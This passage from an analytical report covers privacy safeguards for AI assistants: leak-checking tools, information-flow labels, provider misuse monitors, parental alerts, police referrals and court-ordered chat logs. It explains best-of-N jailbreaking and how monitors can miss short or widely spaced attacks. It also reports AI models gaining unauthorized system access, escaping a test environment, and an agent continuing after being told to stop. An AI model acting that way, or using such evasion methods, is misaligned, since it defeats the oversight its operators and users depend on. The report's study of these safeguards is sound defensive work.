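Filtering that channel works fairly well. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a program that masked unneeded fields before messages or memory entries went through. In 120 scenarios, it reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. A supervisor's designer could go further and have a fixed program write the report instead of the assistant, by filling in a form with the recipient, the attachment's type and so on. The assistant then couldn't include the doctor's letter in it.

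### PrivacyChecker: a decision about each piece of information

Suppose Ana's manager emails to ask whether she is free on Thursday morning, and her assistant finds a hospital appointment in her calendar. Trying to be helpful, the assistant may well reply that she isn't free because she will be at the hospital.

PrivacyChecker, which Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy in Action*, developed, makes the model stop before it writes the reply. The model first lists each piece of information it might share, using the five parameters of contextual integrity. It then decides whether sharing each one is appropriate:

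| Information | Recipient | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is busy on Thursday morning | Her manager | Share |
| Ana has a hospital appointment | Her manager | Withhold |

The reply then says that Ana can't make Thursday morning and asks about the afternoon.

Models need this step because they often leak information that they can identify as sensitive. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether information was sensitive, it answered correctly 98% of the time. But when it acted as an agent, it leaked private information in 33.1% of 493 invented cases, even when prompted to be discreet. Its written reasoning rarely mentioned privacy. With PrivacyChecker, the leak rate fell to 8.3%.

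Wang and colleagues also compared it with an earlier supervisor based on contextual integrity, which other researchers had developed for filling in forms:

| Model | Leaks with the earlier supervisor | Leaks with PrivacyChecker | Helpfulness out of 3 (earlier supervisor, PrivacyChecker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 8.3% | 2.52, 2.45 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 2.48, 2.40 |

PrivacyChecker leaked about half as often as the earlier supervisor, but its answers were slightly less helpful. The comparison somewhat favors PrivacyChecker, because its developers ran the test and the tasks involved whole messages, while the earlier supervisor was designed for entering one field at a time. Still, considering every piece of information before writing seems to be a real improvement.

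PrivacyChecker also worked with live connections to Gmail and the note-taking app Notion, using accounts filled with invented data. OpenAI's o3 leaked in 26.3% of cases without PrivacyChecker and in 5.3% when PrivacyChecker ran as a separate tool. Tasks that involved a third app were harder. In 36 such cases with two agents, a version built into the assistant's instructions reduced leaks only from 28.6% to 16.7%.

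The separate tool is the version most like a supervisor. It reads the draft email and a log of what the assistant has done, so it has a wide view. Its authority is weak because only the assistant's instructions require the assistant to get approval before sending.

The remaining failures suggest that good judgment isn't enough to prevent leaks. Wang and colleagues examined 36 leaks by DeepSeek-R1 that occurred despite PrivacyChecker. In 18, the model wrongly decided that sharing was fine. In another 11, it correctly decided to withhold the information but put it in the message anyway. A program outside the model could have blocked those 11 messages if it had been set up to detect that information.

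### Information flow control: labels that limit where data may go

Information flow control gives each piece of data a label that limits where it may go, and anything made from that data inherits the label. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, built a system of this kind called FlowSeal. If Ana's assistant tried to send her landlord information from her doctor's letter, FlowSeal would work roughly like this:

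1. The letter has a label that marks it as protected and names Ana as its owner.
2. When the assistant opens the letter, a program outside the model records that the assistant has now read protected data.
3. The assistant writes "Ana will be recovering from surgery until May". This sentence comes from the letter, so it inherits the label.
4. The assistant tries to email the sentence to the landlord. The program intercepts the email because the landlord isn't on Ana's list of trusted recipients.
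5. A separate language model compares the draft with the letter and answers "BLOCKED". The assistant can then ask for Ana's permission.

Let ℓ(c) be the level of protection on content c, and ℓ(d) the level that destination d may receive. The program lets an email through only if

ℓ(c) ⊑ ℓ(d), or declassify(c, d) = SAFE.

The symbol ⊑ means "is no higher than". The first condition holds when the recipient may receive data at that level. Declassify is the separate model's decision that the draft reveals nothing from a protected record. Shim and colleagues prove that protected data can't reach an unapproved recipient unless this model wrongly answers "SAFE". The proof assumes that the labels are right and that every outgoing message passes through the program. How often the model answers wrongly remains uncertain.

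Agents protected by FlowSeal seem to leak private information rarely. In simulations, an outsider tried to get private information out of an agent by disguising the request as ordinary work. These attacks extracted between 43.8% and 75.6% of the private items from agents that relied on an earlier set of written instructions. With FlowSeal, the figure was between 0% and 3.3% across all the attacks in the tests. In a smaller live test with Gmail and Notion, one attack extracted 34.7% of the items from an agent using PrivacyChecker, another defense, and none from an agent using FlowSeal. Agents with FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defenses. Shim and colleagues didn't test prompt injection, so the results don't show how well FlowSeal would handle hidden instructions in an email.

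FlowSeal would probably catch the doctor's letter that reviewers like those in Chrome and Claude Code let through, but to do so, its separate model needs the full text of the protected records the assistant has read. FlowSeal limits this model's output to one word, since an explanation could reveal what the letter says. A supervisor can therefore see a lot and still pass on very little. The limit doesn't protect Ana from whoever runs the model, unless the model runs on her own device or in hardware the operator can't inspect.

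Labels can protect correspondents too, because the owner of a record doesn't have to be the user. In some of the tests, the agent's user held another person's diagnosis, and a third person tried to obtain it. FlowSeal lets the agent ask the patient for consent. If emails from Ana's sister carried the sister's label, Ana's assistant couldn't tell a cousin about the sister's divorce without asking the sister. Correspondents would then have a say in what is shared about them, which Muse and Chrome don't give them, although the sister might soon tire of being asked.

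The list of trusted recipients is a weak point. If Ana adds her friend Marta to it, a payslip meant for Ana's tax adviser can go to Marta without any check on its contents. For attachments such as payslips, it would be safer to approve a recipient for one type of document at a time.

Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information flow control to anyone who can adopt only one advanced defense. It is the only method they surveyed that covers both leaks from combining harmless facts and leaks that build up over several sessions. The phone study's most sensitive findings came from combining records in this way. But if only Ana's documents are labeled as protected, a list of everyone she writes to can still leave the system freely.

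### Testing a supervisor for its own leaks

None of these experiments measured how much information a supervisor leaks. PrivacyPeek measured how much an agent collects, and AgentLeak measured how much one agent passes to another, but neither included a supervisor.

The phone study and the re-identification tests used real people's data, while the agent tests relied mostly on invented records, such as those GPT-4o wrote from templates for PrivacyPeek. Invented records make it easy to list in advance which facts are private. In a real mailbox, a friend may mention a miscarriage halfway through an email about lunch, and no field marks it as medical. Agents could do better or worse with real mail than in these tests. Lahjouji and Colaco also found no benchmark that follows an agent across all the data it uses under a single privacy policy.

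Researchers could adapt PrivacyPeek to fill part of this gap. They could give a supervisor 100 payslip emails, 50 of them with the wrong attachment, and run the test three times: once with full content, once with a redacted copy, and once with only the attachment's type and month. Each time, they would count the errors the supervisor caught and the unnecessary private facts it received. Afterwards they would turn off its tools and ask it what the users earn. If full content helped it catch only two or three more errors, few users would have a good reason to let it read their payslips.

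## Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring of records that customers hold

A supervisor may need to keep what it reads, because some harm is visible only across several conversations. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each built a monitor that looks for such harm in stored records. They disagreed at first about who should hold the records, but ended up with similar systems.

Both monitors cover the use of a company's models in general, not just in personal assistants. They look mostly for serious misuse by people, such as cyberattacks and work on biological weapons, but their other targets include agents that exceed their authority. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop, as Summer Yue's agent did.

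Both companies had recent reasons to worry about agents. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* links to the company's report of three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* reports that two unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

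### The 30-day rule

Many businesses had contracts for zero data retention, under which a provider doesn't keep prompts and responses after processing a request. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Businesses using these models had to let Anthropic, or in some cases a cloud provider such as Amazon, keep their prompts and responses for 30 days.

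By default, no Anthropic employee can read these records, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. If an automated system flags a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. It may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

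One of the attacks Anthropic wants to catch is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request and hopes that one gets through. Suppose each version has a 1% chance. With 300 versions, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

A monitor that compares requests could recognize the attack long before the 300th, even though each request may look ordinary on its own.

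Stolen passwords are another reason to compare requests over time. A thief using an employee's account may send requests that each look ordinary, so that only a change from the employee's usual behavior reveals the theft. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* mentions an attack on about 50 organizations in which an AI agent handed tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

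A system can't detect behavior over time unless it keeps some information, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). But a monitor might need to keep only one line about each session, such as "asked about a weakness in a company's software", and could delete the text. That would expose far less information, but the monitor would have to write the line before anyone knew which details would matter.

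The reason for a 30-day period is also unclear. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic argues for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" without showing that it needs exactly 30 days. An attacker who waits five weeks between steps might escape a monitor that keeps only 30 days of data. Keeping data longer would make that harder but, as with the phone logs, would also reveal more about everyone else.

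### Why businesses objected

If a bank let Anthropic keep its prompts, one more company held its data, so the bank had to notify its customers, change contracts and satisfy internal rules about storage. Many businesses must also follow rules on who may see legal documents, non-public financial information or reports on drug safety. Their own employees had the training and clearance to read this material, but Anthropic's reviewers didn't. Help Net Security concludes that customers objected only to who did the reviewing.

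Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, also declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, because that would have exposed its private questions.

In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt it. It still considered the rule essential for catching attacks that span several requests.

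### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI didn't follow Anthropic. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on August 19, it promised to keep offering zero data retention and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's existing checks for customers with zero data retention looked at each interaction separately, and the new system would compare related ones.

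Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation could be innocent, but together they might suggest a cyberattack.

The system works roughly like this:

1. A company's software sends a prompt to OpenAI's model, and the model responds.
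2. The prompt and response go into storage that the company controls. OpenAI has also developed a version in which they stay on its own servers, encrypted with a key that the company controls.
3. Automated software reads related interactions together and looks for signs of misuse.
4. If it finds any, the company gets the full alert. OpenAI gets only a category and a severity.
5. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to enforce its rules. The company can investigate in its own records, and can share some of them with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

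OpenAI's staff therefore see the least of anyone in Ana's payslip example, though a program still has to read the records to produce the signal.

The narrow signal makes appeals awkward. If the monitor mistakes a hospital's vaccine research for work on a weapon, OpenAI's staff can't check, so the hospital has to accept the decision or show them the research. When OpenAI announced the system, The Indian Express noted that the company had explained little about how it would handle false positives.

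Zero retention has exceptions. If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse in an image, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review, because the law requires it to report such material. OpenAI's current terms also let it withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice. It can then keep encrypted records on its own servers, without human review unless the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can also let its staff read content that its classifiers have flagged.

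### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1 and opened a public beta on November 23. It had consulted more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks. Eight members of the banks' Analysis and Resilience Center worked on four questions: who holds the data, who holds the keys, what automated review can see, and when a person may look.

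Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. For nearly twelve weeks, it gave up monitoring that it had called essential in August, at least for those customers. Perhaps it considered large, known companies a small risk, although stolen business passwords were one of its reasons for the rule. It may also have worried about losing these customers to OpenAI.

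EFS still requires 30 days of records, but they now go into the customer's own cloud storage. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the customer holds the encryption keys and that the cloud service occasionally runs 15-minute scans of the stored data with Anthropic's software.

The records can include prompts, responses and the model's reasoning, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). They are in a sealed format that the customer's staff can't read directly. This probably also prevents administrators from browsing colleagues' conversations.

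When the monitor finds something suspicious, it creates a report called a Safety Case. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, by Abdullahi, lists some of its contents: the category of harm, the status of the case, and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts. The report contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team looks at the transcripts, presumably in the company's own logs, and reports back to Anthropic within seven days. Anthropic also gets an alert and some metadata, but can't open the transcripts.

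Amazon sells access to AI models through Amazon Bedrock, where it runs the monitor and the data never leaves Amazon's systems. Google does the same for the Claude models it manages. Anthropic runs the monitor for customers who use its own platform.

EFS excludes files that customers upload for later use and the containers in which Claude runs code. Claude Managed Agents, a service that hosts agents and stores their sessions, doesn't run under EFS. This gap is important for anyone building a personal assistant, because the service is meant for agents that remember things and keep working in the cloud.

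Anthropic's documentation describes another exception, under which Anthropic may keep flagged prompts and responses for up to two years even when a customer has zero retention. This is hard to reconcile with EFS, in which flagged content is supposed to stay with the customer. Some customers can at least find out about such exceptions. According to Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, an entry appears in the customer's activity feed if Anthropic preserves severely harmful content for an investigation.

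The three arrangements compare as follows:

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the records are | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | In the customer's cloud storage | In the customer's storage, or encrypted on OpenAI's servers |
| Who controls the keys | Usually the company storing the records; some customers can add their own | The customer | The customer |
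| What the monitor reads | Prompts and responses | Prompts, responses and the model's reasoning | Prompts and responses |
| Who can review a flag | Approved Anthropic staff | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| What the provider's staff can see | The flagged conversation | An alert and metadata | Category and severity |

All these monitors have a wide view, which can help a company discover a pattern, but they have little immediate authority and aren't designed to stop an agent at once. Yue exchanged messages with her agent for about three minutes. A monitor that scans stored records periodically could easily miss an exchange that short, and a review within seven days would come far too late. Under EFS, Anthropic still checks individual requests in real time, and the slower monitor adds to those checks.

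### Software that reads what employees can't

The DeepLearning.AI article objects that "our employees can't see it" doesn't mean "our systems can't see it". A provider's software has to decrypt the records to scan them, wherever they are stored. A company can normally let a program use its encryption key without sharing a copy, and can withdraw that permission later, but the program can read the records while the permission lasts.

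The objection is right, though the provider's systems already read every prompt to answer it. The monitor also stores a copy and searches it for wrongdoing. Someone can steal that copy or demand it in court.

Anthropic says that only automated systems can reach the content, and that it doesn't use this data to train models or classifiers. OpenAI also relies on automated review and on keys that its staff don't have. Customers still have to trust that the software does only what the company says it does. Gogia thinks such a system is entirely feasible and that the hard part is verifying it.

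Suppose there are 20 categories of misuse and five levels of severity. A flag can then take one of 100 values, which amounts to

log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits,

or less than the eight bits that computers usually use to store one letter. A monitor that sends a single flag of this kind can't reveal a doctor's letter. However, a program that also sends transcript numbers, times or free text can reveal more, and so can one that sends thousands of flags. A customer therefore needs to know what else the program can send, and that it can't quietly change.

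Technology can provide some of this assurance. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali discusses encryption and remote attestation, in which a computer proves which software it is running. Meta plans to use similar protections in its Confidential VM. Tetali argues that these methods give stronger guarantees than a policy alone, and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are a problem because a customer who has checked one version of the monitor has to check the next one.

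As of late November, OpenAI was also at an early stage of testing private inference, which would hide prompts and responses from the company even while its model processes them. That would answer the objection much better than moving the stored records does.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published an independent audit of its design when it announced its plans. OpenAI's terms now refer to a technical white paper, which should help experts examine the system, but a company's account of its own software is weaker evidence than an outside test.

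### Four hundred innocent records

A monitor that makes few mistakes can still expose many innocent records, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose agents take 20,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

- Harmful actions caught: 95% × 10 = 9.5
- Innocent actions flagged: 2% × 19,990 ≈ 400

A reviewer who opens every flagged record will read about 400 innocent ones for 9.5 real catches, so only one flag in 43 is right. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of innocent records instead, the reviewer opens about 80 innocent records and one flag in nine is right.

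Claude Code's two-stage classifier happens to have the same false-alarm rate of 0.4%. If a monitor for these 20,000 actions had that classifier's error rates, with or without the second stage, the results would be:

| Monitor | Innocent records opened | Harmful actions caught, of 10 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 2% | 400 | 9.5 | 2.3% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.4% | 80 | 9.5 | 10.6% |
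| Same rates as Claude Code's fast filter | 1,699 | 9.3 | 0.5% |
| Same rates as both of its stages | 80 | 8.3 | 9.4% |

With the fast filter alone, a reviewer would open about 1,600 more harmless records for each additional harmful action caught. That might be worthwhile if the action could shut down a hospital, but not if it was an email to the wrong person.

A monitor that catches 95% of harmful actions could wrongly flag only about one innocent action in 2,100 if half of its flags are to be right. If there were one harmful action instead of 10, even the monitor that wrongly flags 0.4% of innocent actions would expose about 80 innocent records while probably catching the harmful one. Nearly all of the innocent records exposed would belong to people who use their assistants for ordinary errands.

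A monitor that compares sessions might raise fewer flags, since it looks for patterns instead of judging each action. But each flag can cover several conversations. If each false alarm led a reviewer to open five transcripts, 80 false alarms would expose 400 transcripts.

Companies can reduce false alarms by changing what they forbid, as well as by making the monitor apply the rules more accurately. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the company's newest cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests. Part of the improvement came from allowing people to use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them.

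The harm also depends on who opens the records. EFS gives control to the customer. If that customer is the bank where Ana works, a false alarm might lead a colleague on its security team to open her settlement agreement with a former employer. The bank would prefer this to having a stranger at Anthropic read it, but Ana might well prefer the stranger. If Ana reviewed the flag herself, she would see only what she could already read.

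So false alarms and the choice of reviewer account for much of the loss of privacy. Moving the records into a customer's storage helps the company that owns the storage, but doesn't by itself reduce the number of innocent records that somebody opens.

### One person at home

Neither of the new systems covers consumers. The terms for someone who uses an AI model at home depend on how they reach it:

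| How the person uses the model | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|
| Claude Free, Pro, Max or Ultra | Zero retention isn't available, and Anthropic already kept these conversations before the 30-day rule |
| ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus or Pro | OpenAI's zero-retention controls don't apply, and the user's existing data settings do |
| Their own agent through Anthropic's API | By default, prompts and responses for 30 days with the strongest models, and none with others |
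| Their own agent through OpenAI's API | By default, monitoring logs for up to 30 days; some features store data until the user deletes it |

An API is an interface that lets a program such as OpenClaw send requests to a model. Some API features have their own retention rules.

According to a copy of Anthropic's data policy on the site SkillsMP, Anthropic keeps data from Claude's consumer plans for five years if the user allows training on it and for 30 days if not. The copy is from May 2026 and isn't on Anthropic's own site, so users may want to check their current settings.

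Gogia says that zero retention moves the work of investigating to the customer. A bank can pay a security team to do that work, but a person at home like Ana has no such team and would have to read the alerts herself.

The number of alerts might be manageable. If her assistant takes 50 actions a day, it will take 20,000 in 400 days. A monitor that wrongly flags 2% of them would send her a false alert about once a day, and one that wrongly flags 0.4% would do so about once every five days. If 10 of the 20,000 actions were harmful, she would also get a real warning about every six weeks. She would probably stop reading daily alerts, as people do with frequent permission prompts, but would be more likely to keep reading alerts that came every few days.

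Each alert would also have to be easy for Ana to understand. A security team with the right tools can use a category and a transcript number, but Ana needs a message such as "Your assistant sent your October payslip to an address you haven't used before", with a button that opens the email.

Sending flags only to the user makes sense when the assistant is at fault. If the assistant emails the wrong person, Ana has good reason to fix the mistake, and the provider doesn't need to know about it. But a warning about a user who is planning a cyberattack is useless if it goes only to that user, so a provider wants its own signal even when it can't see the content. A design for the home could handle the two cases separately, so that the company never receives a signal about mistakes such as a misaddressed payslip.

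If somebody steals Ana's password and uses her assistant to search her mail, an alert inside the same account will reach the thief, who can dismiss it. The alert should instead go to another device that she has already registered, and changing that device should take longer than a thief is likely to have access to the account.

Consumer assistants have other kinds of supervision. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that users can set and a separate check before the company's always-on agents act. For Ana's payslip, a check before sending is more useful than a monitor that finds a pattern days later. A longer record would help her more with slow problems, such as an assistant that has been hiding one sender's emails for a month. She could keep that record on her own computer and run a monitor there that reports only to her, though a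 small model on a home computer would probably miss more than Anthropic's or OpenAI's would.

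## Alerts to parents, referrals to police and court orders for logs

A monitor on Ana's own computer might report only to her, but companies already run monitors that report to other people, including a user's parents and the police. A court can also order a company to give its records to the other side in a lawsuit. The clearest cases so far involve chatbots, not assistants that act on email and files. A chatbot mostly receives what its user types, so a supervisor that read a whole mailbox would have far more to report, much of it about other people.

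### What ChatGPT tells parents

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's conversations with him. A month later, the company introduced parental controls. Once a parent and a teenager aged 13 to 17 link their accounts, the parent can change some of the teen's settings and receive alerts. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) explains that a conversation suggesting a serious risk goes to a human reviewer. If the reviewer agrees that it is dangerous, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and app notification.

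OpenAI's first alerts to parents were about self-harm. In July 2026, it also began telling parents when it bans a teen's account over violence, according to *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026). In August, it added alerts about disordered eating.

OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* says that an alert to a parent may briefly describe the type of concern, mention any ban on the account, and advise on where to find help. The alert never includes the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff can't provide a transcript either. The teen can unlink their account from the parent's at any time, but the parent then gets a notice.

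So the monitor sees a lot but reports little to the third party, about as much as the category-and-severity record of Ana's payslip contained. A teenager can therefore ask about sex or complain about her parents without their reading it. The monitor also has little authority here, since the parent decides what to do.

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) admits that some alerts will be false alarms, but argues that alerting a parent is better than staying silent. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, called the controls "a good starting point" when they came out.

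A year later, Torney's organization was much more critical. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and played teenagers in crisis. They talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, and no parent got an alert. Longer tests on older accounts did produce some:

| Test in 2026 | Prompts | Prompts that called for crisis help, according to psychiatrists | Alerts |
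|---|---|---|---|
| July to mid-August | 990 | 541 | 2, arriving three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure |
| Late August to September | 450 | 251 | 2, each within an hour of testing on that topic |

Two alerts for 251 prompts overstates the problem, because a parent needs only one alert about suicide. The lack of alerts from the new accounts is stronger evidence. OpenAI replied that linking can take several hours while it checks the parent's identity, and that it aims to send alerts within an hour after that, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Some links in the test were less than three hours old, but some older links also produced no alerts.

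Common Sense Media suspects that alerts depend more on weeks of worrying conversations than on how serious any one conversation is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework could disclose a crisis without triggering an alert to her parents.

The two later alerts also didn't give the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether it had happened an hour or a week earlier. Adding the time would make an alert more useful and barely reduce the teenager's privacy.

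OpenAI hasn't made it easy to judge its human review of flagged chats. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, one critic, Golin, asks how many chats the company flags each day, how many people review them, and how long they spend on each.

In one test case, an invented 14-year-old, Amara, lived with an abusive father, and a tester warned ChatGPT that he would kill her if it contacted him. An alert could have put a real girl in that situation in danger, though Common Sense Media treats the missing alerts as failures. A teen can link to only one parent or guardian at a time, so there might be no safer adult to tell. Adults have a better arrangement, Trusted Contact, in which the user chooses who hears about a suicide risk.

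### The banned account in Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and had described scenes of gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI banned the account but didn't report it. The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* says OpenAI's rule was to report only an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

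On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teaching assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account only after the police released her name.

Sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O’Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company would refer the banned account to the police if it discovered the account now. OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible because someone planning violence may not mention the target, means and timing to a chatbot. The company also promised the Canadian police a direct contact and said it would get better at detecting banned users who return. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called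 the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", DW reports.

O'Leary's letter suggests that OpenAI had begun revising its criteria some months earlier, perhaps before the shooting. If so, the revision didn't prompt it to review this account again. OpenAI has since reviewed past cases, according to a statement from the minister's office reported in Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*. A company can review past cases only if it has kept the records, which is an argument for keeping them longer.

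OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, sets out the current procedure:

1. Automated tools scan what users write and how they behave.
2. A trained reviewer reads a flagged conversation in context, including any pattern over time.
3. If the user has broken the rules badly enough, OpenAI bans the account. The user can appeal.
4. A few of the most serious cases go to a deeper investigation.
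5. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

The threshold is still "imminent and credible". OpenAI has changed how much evidence it needs to conclude that a case meets it.

### For and against a monitor that informs

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026. The province alleges that the company's reviewers recommended telling the police and that its leaders refused, and it argues that one phone call could have prevented the deaths at Tumbler Ridge (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested these claims. OpenAI has sought dismissal of dozens of similar claims brought on behalf of victims and their families, arguing that the cases belong in a Canadian court.

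The province's argument is strong in one respect. OpenAI knew something the police didn't, and a ban only stops someone from using an account. It doesn't make them less dangerous, and the company can no longer see what they are planning unless it finds their next account.

It is unclear whether a call to police would have stopped the attack. Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago* reports that police had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. Given that history, a warning about the chats might have alarmed them or just led to another visit. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, cautions against assuming that one report would certainly have prevented the attack.

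Other referrals have led to convictions. A Florida man pleaded guilty in August 2026 to charges that included written threats to kill, after OpenAI told the FBI what he had written to ChatGPT about his ex-girlfriend. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* describes this case and a more troubling one. In September, a woman wrote to Claude, in a conversation she called her diary, that she would shoot up her local sheriff's office, and the next day she mentioned a new gun. Anthropic's reviewers told the police, who arrested her on a felony charge.

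Florida's law covers a threat made in any way that lets another person see it. That probably excludes a paper diary kept in a drawer but might include a chat, partly because the provider's staff can read it. Monitoring could therefore help make private writing a crime.

A referral can also send armed police to someone harmless. In November 2026, a man in South Korea told Claude that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic told the FBI, which asked the Korean police for help. The police searched his apartment eight days after the messages. They found no explosives, and he said he had been joking, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'*. Anthropic could hardly ignore a bomb threat against its own staff, but eight days would have been far too slow if he had meant it.

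OpenAI gave a similar reason for its caution before Tumbler Ridge. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a critical account by the law firm Edelson, mentions the company's concern that unannounced police visits could distress a young person.

The number of users makes the problem worse. ChatGPT has more than a billion a week, so if one in 100,000 wrote something alarming in a given week, reviewers would have more than 10,000 cases, presumably including many novelists and people who were joking. Some people with violent thoughts might also stop mentioning them to a chatbot if they expected to be reported to the police, and then it couldn't point them to help.

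Bruno thinks that reporting every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police, but that the public can't check a company's threshold for reporting if the company keeps it secret. Publishing the threshold and the number of referrals would help with that. Canada's Bill C-34 would impose safety duties on chatbot companies, including protocols for crises that involve violence, and require them to publish safety plans. Parliament hadn't passed it by late September, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

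### Twenty million conversations

A company can choose whether to send alerts, but it can't simply refuse a court order for logs. The New York Times and other publishers and authors are suing OpenAI for using their work to train its models. To find out what ChatGPT produces, the news organizations asked for 120 million conversation logs. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, and they accepted. In October 2025, OpenAI instead proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works.

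Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this in November and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. According to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, the judges reasoned that conversations that don't reproduce a newspaper's articles can still show whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers, which matters for OpenAI's fair use defense. They accepted that users have a real interest in privacy, but thought it was sufficiently protected because the sample was small, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order limits how the parties may use the material.

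Language models can often identify people in redacted text, so the court order on how the logs may be used is an important safeguard. It still applies if the redaction fails.

The order apparently still stands. In July 2026 the news organizations asked for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversation logs outside the sample of 20 million chats and hiding its ability to search for their content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI denied violating an order to preserve records and opposed sanctions that could stop it from relying on the sample (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). By early November the parties were waiting for a ruling that could decide the case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

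The people who asked ChatGPT about a rash or a divorce were not parties to this lawsuit. A court could also order a company to preserve or hand over a supervisor's records. If Ana's landlord sued her, his lawyer might ask for the log of everything her assistant did with his emails. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days has little to hand over, but a court order to preserve them may require it to stop deleting. Only records that were never made, or were properly deleted beforehand, are safe from such a demand.

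Judge Stein also distinguished ChatGPT's users from people whose phones were tapped, because the users had voluntarily submitted their words to OpenAI. Ana also submits her words voluntarily when she types a request. But her sister and her tax adviser wrote to Ana, not to an AI company, so the distinction applies to them less well if their letters end up in the supervisor's log. A court might have to weigh their privacy differently.

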